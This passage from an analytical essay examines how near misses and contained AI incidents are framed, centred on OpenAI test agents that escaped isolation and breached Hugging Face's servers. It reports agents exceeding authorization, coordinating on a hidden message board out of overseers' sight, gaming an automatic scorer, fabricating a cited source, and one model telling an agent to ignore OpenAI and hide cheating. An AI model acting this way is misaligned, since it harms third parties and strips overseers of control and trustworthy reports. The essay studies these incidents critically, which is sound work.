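Comparing polls from before and after the incidents of 2026 would not isolate the effect of vulnerability framing. Suppose the Wisconsin survey of October 2025 were repeated in October 2026 and found that ten percentage points more Americans considered AI risky. Some of that rise might come from vulnerability framing in the news. But people would also have learned that the incidents happened, which even the most reassuring article would have told them. They might also have lost work to AI, used a better chatbot, or heard a politician talk about the subject.

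The same problem arises on a much smaller scale in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after the talk. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

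That figure makes the change look larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The 15 people who had known little about the subject changed most. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

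Only about an hour separated the two surveys, so other news can't explain much of the change. But the event included a talk, counterarguments from a moderator and audience questions, and participants may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Without a second audience that heard the same facts in different words, there is no way to tell how much the framing contributed. A national poll covering several months would also lack this comparison, and there would be many more competing explanations for any change.

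A news site could test the effect of framing by randomly showing visitors one of two headlines above the same article, and a pollster could randomly give respondents one of two descriptions before asking for their opinion. Either would provide much better evidence than comparing readers of different newspapers, because people choose newspapers that suit their views. A reader who already fears AI, for example, may prefer the paper that says a failure "almost" happened.

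### The missing experiment

A good experiment would compare different accounts of the same incident. The hospital case would work well, because a writer can truthfully stress either the lucky timing of the password's expiry or the rule that made it expire. Every version would include both facts, the agent's command and the number of records, so that only the emphasis and the speaker differed.

| What varies | Versions |
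|---|---|
| Stated closeness | The agent "almost erased" the records, or "did not erase" them |
| Stated reason for containment | The lucky timing, or the password rule |
| Speaker | The company that built the agent, a newspaper, or a group campaigning for AI regulation |

This gives 12 versions. A thirteenth group would read one of the newspaper versions with the added fact that nobody noticed the command for six hours. Comparing this group with the one that read the same version without the fact would show whether a new fact has a larger effect than a new phrase.

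Two control conditions would be better than one. One group would read nothing, and the other would read about an agent that clears out a test database without any trouble, much as some of Li and colleagues' participants read only about a chatbot's intended use. If the trouble-free story also raised perceived risk, thinking about AI agents in hospitals would be enough to worry people, and the near miss would explain less of the increase.

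With 15 groups of 400 people, the experiment would need 6,000 participants and would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. Comparing all the "almost" versions with all the "did not" versions would detect differences less than half that size. This matters because the effect of wording alone may well be small. To allow for a quarter of participants dropping out before a follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit 8,000. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments.

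The researchers should ask separately how dangerous such agents feel, how often incidents like this happen, and how likely the next one is to destroy records. They should also ask about support for a specific rule with a stated cost, since people can favour "regulation" without agreeing on what it means. They could also survey a smaller sample of managers who decide what AI agents may access, and ask whether they would remove an agent's access to a live database.

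The follow-up would ask the same questions about six weeks later, without repeating the story. Some participants should answer only then, because people who have already given an opinion may try to stay consistent with it. If the difference between "almost" and "did not" had disappeared by then, a single account would probably do little to change long-term support for a policy, though repeated accounts still might.

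Researchers who invent an incident have to tell participants the truth afterwards. If they wait until the follow-up, thousands of people will spend six weeks believing that a hospital nearly lost its records. Using a real but little-known incident would avoid this, as long as it was documented in enough detail for every version of the description to be true and the researchers checked which participants had already heard of it.

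## How have developers, journalists and advocates described contained AI incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next seven weeks, the two companies, outside reviewers and journalists described the event as a security incident, a warning shot, an accidental attack and a failure of incident response. Most of these descriptions fit the same facts. The accounts differ more in which facts they include than in tone, and the experiments suggest that new facts influence readers more than a change in wording.

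### The breach of Hugging Face

The main accounts agree on the outline. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that the models would show their full ability. It still intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with each other, but they got around both limits while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

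Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

The known damage was limited. According to a later Hugging Face report quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. The company found no changes to the models and software its users download.

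The word "averted" therefore applies only to the worse damage that could have followed the break-in. In the break-in itself, a real company lost its credentials and had to rebuild some of its systems. The clearest example of worse damage is tampering with those downloads, which could have spread the harm to many other organisations. The incident counts as contained only by comparison with that wider damage, and someone who regards a break-in of this size as serious harm wouldn't call it contained at all. A headline saying that agents "almost" hacked a company would understate what happened.

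The technical report also describes an incident inside OpenAI that is closer to a textbook near miss. An agent replaced a trusted piece of software with its own version in a store that the company's test machines used. If one of those machines had restarted, it could have run the agent's version automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. It might be fair to say that the agent "almost" gained control of a machine, but OpenAI had told it to hack that machine anyway.

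### Five accounts of the same breach

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) followed with a short announcement on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI released the technical report and a post for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published an outside review the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

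| Account | Worse outcome it implies | Reason it gives for the end of the attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Tampering with models and software that other people download | Its own AI-assisted detection and its staff's response | Who ran the agents, which it did not yet know |
| OpenAI, first announcement, 21 July | None specified, though it expects such incidents to become more common | Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents | The number of agents, their cooperation, and the signs of trouble in May and June |
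| OpenAI, technical report, 26 August | Deliberate attacks by criminals using groups of agents | Hugging Face's response, then OpenAI's own shutdown of the tests | A full review of how staff handled the earlier signs, which was still under way |
| OpenAI, general post, 26 August | "Real loss of control" in future | An OpenAI alert on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over | What ended the attack on Hugging Face |
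| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | None, because they did not study whether the agents would have done worse | Hugging Face cut off access | How well the safeguards worked and how far the compromise went |

Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary", so its first readers probably pictured criminals. When OpenAI came forward five days later, the damage to Hugging Face hadn't changed, but people now saw an accident at a leading AI developer, whose test had escaped, rather than a crime committed with AI. The worse outcomes they could imagine also changed, from criminals demanding a ransom or selling the data to the developer failing to control its next model.

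OpenAI's announcement combined the vulnerability and resilience framings. In the headline, OpenAI said that the two companies were partnering to address a security incident. In the text, it called the incident "unprecedented" and said the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. The announcement omitted facts that the company's leaders may not have known, since they had made the connection only the day before. But an internal team already knew some of them, because in late May it had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet.

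The two documents of 26 August differ more. In the technical report, OpenAI called the breach an "outlier scenario" that involved "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. In the general post, it called the breach a "warning shot". These descriptions are compatible, since a rare event can still reveal a serious danger.

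The report's own timeline makes "rare" harder to accept. Agents left their first message for each other on 12 May, reached the internet by 26 May, and gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June. Hard tasks were also common in this test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from that group. The combination seems to have been predictable when running ExploitGym with these models, though it may be rare in ordinary use.

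OpenAI used "warning shot" to mean evidence that capable agents, "without proper safeguards", can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The phrase is an odd fit because the attack hit its target. It also differs from "almost" because it refers to later attacks, which could be worse even if this one was never likely to do more damage. Readers could take "without proper safeguards" as reassurance that proper safeguards would be enough.

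The outside reviewers' findings made the event look larger. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Both companies had said that the agents were trying to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer would judge them. One of the three reviewers added a more reassuring finding, which Greenblatt (2026) summarizes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents went to great lengths to fool the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

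The review cannot settle how close the breach came to something worse, so it is not proof that the danger was under control or that a catastrophe was near. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI under an agreement that excluded from the review the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and whether the agents would have behaved more harmfully in other circumstances. They also did not see OpenAI's report before its release.

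### Who stopped the agents?

In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In the next paragraph it credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own systems. Both statements are true, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had noticed its agents attacking another company.

The dates in the technical report rule that out. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and it concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

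Luck may also have helped. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut off access, and they don't know why. The cause may have been something as ordinary as a time limit. Hugging Face's staff therefore faced fewer agents on the 13th than they might have, for a reason unrelated to their defences.

OpenAI also emphasised a safeguard that it had not applied to these tests, software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says that the current version would have caught the activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This claim calls for caution because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitor for its investigation, so the current version may have an advantage that the July version would have lacked.

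An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a different monitoring tool led responders to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. An earlier alert in July could easily have met the same response.

### What the headlines selected

Reporters worked from largely the same documents, but their headlines mostly picked out different facts. On 20 July, before anyone had named OpenAI, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) kept close to Hugging Face's statement. On the same day, Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* led with the company's defence. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because safety restrictions on American companies' models had blocked its attempts to do so with them. That headline presented the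 security breach as a story about competition between countries and about open models.

After the August reports, the emphasis moved to what OpenAI had missed. Examples include Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and a CyberScoop headline that traced the agents' behaviour back to May. IANS made the same point to security professionals in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). These headlines alarm readers by pointing to negligence, and none mentions a worse disaster that was narrowly or luckily avoided. Negligence may be at least as worrying, because readers can't blame it on a single unlucky day.

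A single article can also contain both framings. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, opens with "a pit in my stomach" and describes models that slipped "out of their shackles". She later reports that most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed. A Hugging Face employee also told readers that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was in a mode that only simulates the result. Readers who stopped after the opening would have a very different idea of the attack.

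Her article also shows how quickly new details can make an incident look less or more serious. It calls the news that agents had accessed the systems of another company, Modal Labs, a "somewhat shocking twist", and then reports Hugging Face's correction that Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised. The agent had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left open. One reassuring subheading says that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but a month later OpenAI published reasoning in which an agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and discussed going ahead anyway.

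News coverage can also change the figures. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says "thousands" of agents collaborated on the secret message board, but Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the great majority never joined the board, and some of those who found it refused to take part. The total number of agents is among the more reassuring facts in the review, but a short article can easily omit it.

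### Other developers, and OpenAI's reporting system

Other companies have disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. "Misconfigured" places the fault in the set-up of the test. This is reassuring because a company can correct a setting, and the word at least implies that a person made a mistake. But it explains only how the agents could reach outsiders, not why they attacked them or whether they could tell that the targets were real. OpenAI's August post went further and listed faults in the models' own behaviour, such as persisting with tasks that seemed impossible.

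The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. After such a delay, a developer usually knows how the incident ended and has fixed the immediate problem, so it can easily frame the incident in terms of resilience. People who hear about an incident while it is still going on don't yet know how it will end.

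According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

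On 16 September, OpenAI announced a reporting system in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Misalignment here means behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to disclose it publicly.

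Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three reporting tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case.

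So the deadlines don't cover the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. The sensible reason for this is that the company may have to warn other organisations before it publishes anything. But a first notice doesn't have to wait for a full investigation. In July, OpenAI announced its involvement one day after discovering it and published the technical report five weeks later, so a deadline for the first notice alone would have been feasible.

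OpenAI cautions that the six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, and NDTV adds that they don't represent the full range or severity of known cases. The number of published reports will therefore be a poor measure of the danger, as it is with voluntary reports in aviation.

Several outlets covered the six reports at about the same time, so their wording can be roughly compared. The Korea Times referred to "unexpected AI behavior". Axios ran the headline *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). NDTV wrote of ignored orders and concealed mistakes. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* used the subheading "OpenAI agents go rogue".

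One case under that subheading involved a question about large lakes. The model found the right answer by running code, but the user wanted a source from the web, so the model uploaded a file to the internet and cited it. This is dishonest, and it would matter a great deal if the file held private data, but it is far from what most readers will imagine when they see the word "rogue". Other cases fit the word better, including one in which a model wrote instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI and hide its cheating.

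### "It was only a test"

One objection to alarm over the Hugging Face breach is that it happened under artificial conditions. In the technical report, OpenAI stresses that the models lacked the safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that its products have, and that the main model involved was never meant for release. After the incident, the company measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This evidence is relevant to whether ChatGPT might do the same thing on a user's computer.

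However, Hugging Face was not part of the test, and its servers were real. OpenAI had deliberately made the agents more willing to hack, but it had not deliberately weakened the isolation meant to contain them, and that safeguard failed. Developers will presumably keep testing dangerous abilities with other safeguards switched off, so these "test conditions" will recur in the real world.

The behaviour began in training runs rather than hacking tests, and nobody had asked the agents to attack anything. According to the technical report, the agent that first tried to break through OpenAI's controls in May was working on a spreadsheet, and the one that left the first message was looking for a missing file from a protein database. Those runs involved no customers, but one of the models in the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released to the public that month. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted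 for roughly 5% of the activity. That share is large enough to mention but too small to support a claim that a public product hacked Hugging Face.

The hundredfold figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI measured how often a model misbehaves, not how a whole group of such models would behave. If agents acted independently, seven would do about a hundredth of the damage of 700. But in July one agent worked out a way to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it, according to Greenblatt. When agents share discoveries, a few willing ones may be enough to start an attack. A few agents would also have had less help and might have given up, however, so the reduction in harm could be larger than a hundredfold.

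### Does "rogue" hide the company's responsibility?

The second objection concerns blame. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the event a "rogue AI incident". "Rogue" implies that the agents acted alone and against orders, which draws attention to them and away from the decisions of the people who ran them. Those people ran the test with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, let a run continue after the alert in June, and resumed testing on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system.

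OpenAI's writing has a similar slant. The August post repeatedly uses active verbs for the agents, which discover, exploit and gain things. It uses impersonal phrasing for what the staff did not know: the wider implications "were not yet understood" and the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible. The technical report is somewhat plainer about who advised what.

Schneier, who writes about computer security, asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the breach to the Morris worm, which spread out of control in 1988, and describes both as experiments that escaped the lab. A reader replied under his post that prosecutors were able to prove intent in the Morris case, and that OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness. Both Schneier and the reader treat the breach as something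 a company did, perhaps carelessly, with a dangerous tool, and not as the fault of the agents alone.

The reply is that "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" also leaves out important facts. No person chose the target or approved the attack. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others saw the same messages and refused. Readers who hear only about careless staff may conclude that better management is enough to fix the problem, but part of the problem is that the company had trained a model that behaves this way. Calling the agents rogue need not excuse anyone, since a company can be responsible for an agent because it failed to control it.

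It is unclear how much the word "rogue" influences readers, because it is stronger than the human-like phrases that Hou and colleagues tested. The more serious problem may be that it suggests hostility. Gulf News wrote that misalignment may look "less like a science-fiction rebellion" than like a model faking information or exploiting a loophole to finish a task. That describes most of OpenAI's six cases, and much of what happened in July, better than "rogue" does. The breach was still harmful, since Hugging Face would have had to replace its credentials whatever the agents were trying to do.

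### What each speaker stands to gain

Developers have reason to play incidents down, because customers and investors may lose trust and prosecutors may investigate. Financial Express connected OpenAI's new openness with its delayed plan to sell shares to the public. But there is some support for the suspicion that developers use alarm to advertise. In its first announcement, OpenAI described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models.

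OpenAI may also have had a policy motive for calling the incident a "warning shot". On 9 September its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A serious incident strengthens the case for such rules, which would also bind OpenAI's competitors. This doesn't show that the company was insincere, and its actions are better evidence of its sincerity than its wording. By late August it had paused some training and was holding back its largest planned training run, which would be expensive steps to take just for publicity.

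Hugging Face was the victim, but it also had its own interests. It needed to assure customers that their models were safe, and a breach looks more forgivable if the attacker was unlike anything seen before. The company also argued in its statement that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves. That advice may be sound, but hosting such models is the company's business. The company added that it had improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so this seems to be an implicit admission that the old arrangements were too slow.

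Outside reviewers depend on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted computing credits, which they value at about $400,000, for their analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They write that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few organisations are this open about such pressure, and their disclosure gives readers a reason to trust the report's stated findings more than its choice of emphasis.

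Dramatic stories attract readers, but journalists lose trust when they have to issue corrections. The incentive to dramatize is stronger in the first days, when facts are scarce and early reporting is rewarded. Most corrections come later and reach fewer people. The correction about Modal was unusually fast, appearing within a day or so of the first reports. A journalist who waits for the technical report will make fewer mistakes, but many readers will already have formed their opinion from the early stories.

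Advocates also need attention, but they have more to lose from overstatement because their influence depends on people believing their next warning. Schneier drew attention by writing that the breach would have been an international crisis if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. The comparison is a memorable way to ask whether Americans are being too lenient, but it doesn't show how dangerous the breach was.

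Others have asked for specific powers instead. METR wants developers to keep the records that investigators would need to trace an agent's misbehaviour to its cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies won't grant that access, the commenter would consider a law requiring it after sufficiently severe incidents. The case for either proposal doesn't depend on how close the breach came to catastrophe, so it would still hold if the agents turned out to have been less dangerous than they first appeared.

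## When does a vulnerability framing become an exaggeration?

A vulnerability framing becomes an exaggeration when it presents an event as closer to disaster than the evidence supports. Writers often have good evidence that something bad nearly happened but claim that something much worse nearly happened, and they rarely invent the event itself.

A reader can check for exaggeration by naming the averted outcome, listing the steps that still had to happen before it, and asking whether there is evidence that each step was likely. In the hospital example, "almost erased 40,000 patient records" passes this check because only the expired password stopped the command. The newspaper has no evidence that the further steps to a death were likely, so "almost killed a patient" is an exaggeration.

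A series of likely steps can still lead to an unlikely outcome. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. There is also no agreed probability above which it is fair to say a failure "almost" happened, so the test won't settle close cases. It is more useful for finding the first step in a chain of events that the evidence doesn't support.

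### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an episode from spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. An intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and US forces made plans to intercept it.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Officials called off the operation to intercept the ship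 after they examined the report more closely.

A chatbot that answers a question wrongly isn't clearly acting outside its intended limits, so "near miss" fits this case better than "contained AI incident". According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, CNN similarly described the danger as people acting on false information, not an AI system escaping control.

Several averted outcomes are possible, and the published evidence supports them very unevenly.

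| Averted outcome | What still had to happen | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US forces board the ship on false grounds | Officials fail to catch the error in time | Aircraft were in the air, boarding teams were preparing, and the check came just before the planned operation |
| A diplomatic crisis | The boarding goes ahead and China protests | No direct evidence, but a strong protest seems very likely |
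| Deaths during the boarding | The crew resists, or someone makes a fatal mistake | None |
| War between the United States and China | The boarding leads to military retaliation, and both governments fail to stop the fighting from spreading | One anonymous source's opinion |
| A world war | Other powers join in | None |

The evidence for the first row is fairly good. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprinted a long extract from CNN's article showing who supported each claim. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. So at least three people gave the details that make the boarding seem imminent.

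All of the sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell who saw the preparations and who only heard about them. Several may also have relied on the same colleague. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN. It later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The error would be much stranger if the cargo was furniture than if it was industrial equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. With such equipment, a human analyst might have made the same mistake, and Washington would have had an easier time defending a boarding.

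We also don't know why officials took a second look, which matters even more. Commanders may always review the intelligence behind a boarding before giving the final order, in which case a safeguard worked, though rather late. Or one officer may have happened to notice an odd sentence. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that there is no information on how anyone verified the report before it reached the people preparing the operation. "Almost boarded a Chinese ship" is still a reasonable description, but it would be less so if the check was routine and rarely missed anything.

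Earlier errors don't settle this either. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable mistakes had happened before. To estimate how often future mistakes will get through, one would need to know how many earlier ones there were and how far each got before somebody noticed.

### How a boarding became a world war

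The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. In the extract that Slashdot reprinted, CNN wrote that any operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". This is a much weaker claim, because it describes conflict as a possible consequence, while the source implied that war was close.

The source may have had good reasons, such as a Chinese warship escorting the vessel, but nobody has published any. Past crises suggest a boarding alone would probably not have been enough to start a war. In 1993 the United States claimed a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. US forces shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty targeting information, killing three Chinese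 journalists. Two years later a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. China was furious each time, but none of these events led to war.

Three cases can't rule out a risk of several percent, and China's armed forces are much stronger now. The United States was also already fighting a war in the region. Still, the cases make it hard to see war as the natural result of boarding a ship. If a boarding had a 1 in 10 chance of causing deaths, deaths had a 1 in 10 chance of causing Chinese military retaliation, and retaliation had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a war, the chance of war by this route would be 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower, but anyone who says a boarding "almost" caused a war ought to be able to explain why they are high.

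Some outlets that retold the story made the war claim look better supported than it was. In CNN's text, the same source called the report "entirely false" and said that it almost started a war. The Indian Express, in *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, and TechRadar both attributed the two remarks to different people, so their readers would think that CNN had one more source critical of the report than it did.

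Other changes made the planned operation sound more violent. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the United States nearly *attacked* the ship, and TechRadar's headline described components of a weapons program as nuclear arms. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* said CNN had reported that the episode "almost started World War III". It quoted the source's actual words, "almost started a war", a few paragraphs later.

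RadarOnline's tabloid version, *AI Military Mishap Fuels Fears of Accidental Global Conflict* (2026), came out on 28 October. It also invokes World War III, and describes jets armed with missiles, a ship headed for Iran, and a plan to "intercept, board and destroy" it. None of this appears in CNN's extract. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify where the ship was going. RadarOnline refers to its own unnamed sources, but the only anonymous source it quotes spoke to CNN.

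These additions matter because they fill in missing steps. Several things have to go wrong in a boarding before anyone dies, whereas carrying out a plan to destroy a ship is enough to kill people. A reader who applied the test to RadarOnline's account alone might reasonably conclude that war had been close, so the test depends on checking where each fact came from.

A headline can also exaggerate a cause. The Daily Beast blamed the episode on the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January. No published account shows that this analyst used a chatbot because of the strategy. The link is plausible, though, and intelligence officials told CNN that rapid AI adoption is pressuring analysts to work faster.

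Members of Congress differed in how much they claimed. Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump that the episode "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. "Could have easily" sounds more cautious than "almost", but people seem to use it more as a claim about probability, so it needs at least as much evidence. Raskin and Garcia appear to have had only the press reports as evidence.

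Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons were more careful when they asked for investigations, writing of "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination", according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They argued that intelligence reports should contain no AI-generated errors, particularly when a report might prompt action against a nuclear-armed country. Their argument holds even if the risk of war was small, and an investigation could show why officials checked.

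### The drone that attacked nobody

The test applies only if the reported event happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade it to fire. When its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders.

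The society published a summary, and the story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The reasoning in the drone thought experiment may be right. If designers reward a system for destroying targets and not for obeying orders, disobeying might earn it more reward, and a reader can judge this argument without believing that anyone built the drone. But a real case would be evidence about how often such incidents happen and how often they end in disaster, while a thought experiment provides no new data on either.

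Anyone who took the story as a near miss was mistaken, because the simulation never took place, and even a real one would not have put an operator in danger.

### How nuclear regulators measure closeness

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the chance that a particular event at a reactor would have led to the core overheating and being damaged. When a plant has run with faulty equipment that was never needed during that time, they instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

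To estimate how likely an incident was to lead to core damage, the analysts draw a tree of what could have happened next. They count the equipment that failed as failed, but they don't assume the rest was certain to work just because it worked that day. They give each working part its usual chance of failing, multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage, and add up the results.

In a simplified, invented example, a storm cuts a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The other generator works, and nothing else goes wrong. Core damage would have required three more failures: the second generator failing (a 1 in 50 chance), a steam-driven pump that could cool the core without it also failing (1 in 20), and nobody restoring power in time (1 in 10). Multiplying these chances gives a conditional core damage probability of 1 in 10,000. If both generators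 had been healthy, it would have been 1 in 500,000.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at once. Regulators try to allow for such shared causes, but a tree can't include a cause that nobody has thought of.

The NRC calls an event a *precursor* if the probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and a *significant* precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made this a significant precursor. By this estimate, the chance of avoiding core damage was above 99%, even though the discovery was one of the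 most alarming at an American reactor since Three Mile Island.

Similar reasoning would help with the Chinese ship. An analyst would take the false report as given and estimate how often a last-minute check would miss the error. The estimate would be much rougher, because the military has not published a failure rate for its checks as the nuclear industry has for generators. With AI agents, multiplying separate failure rates could also make disaster look far less likely than it is, because an agent that gets around one safeguard may also get around the next.

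### When ten times the risk is still small

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has used "near miss" for events much less serious than Davis-Besse. In annual reactor safety reviews starting with 2010, its nuclear engineer David Lochbaum applied the term to events that led the NRC to send a special inspection team. The NRC tends to do this when an event raises the risk of core damage at least tenfold. Lochbaum counted 14 near misses for 2010.

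This rule relies on the regulator's judgement of what was serious, so the group can't pick events to suit its argument. One possible objection is that the NRC itself calls such events precursors if they pass the threshold of 1 in a million, and very few come near its threshold for a significant precursor. The NRC also sends inspectors partly to find out how serious an event was. It considers more than calculated risk when deciding whether to send them, and some of the teams Lochbaum counted were investigating security problems, for which a meltdown probability is hard to calculate.

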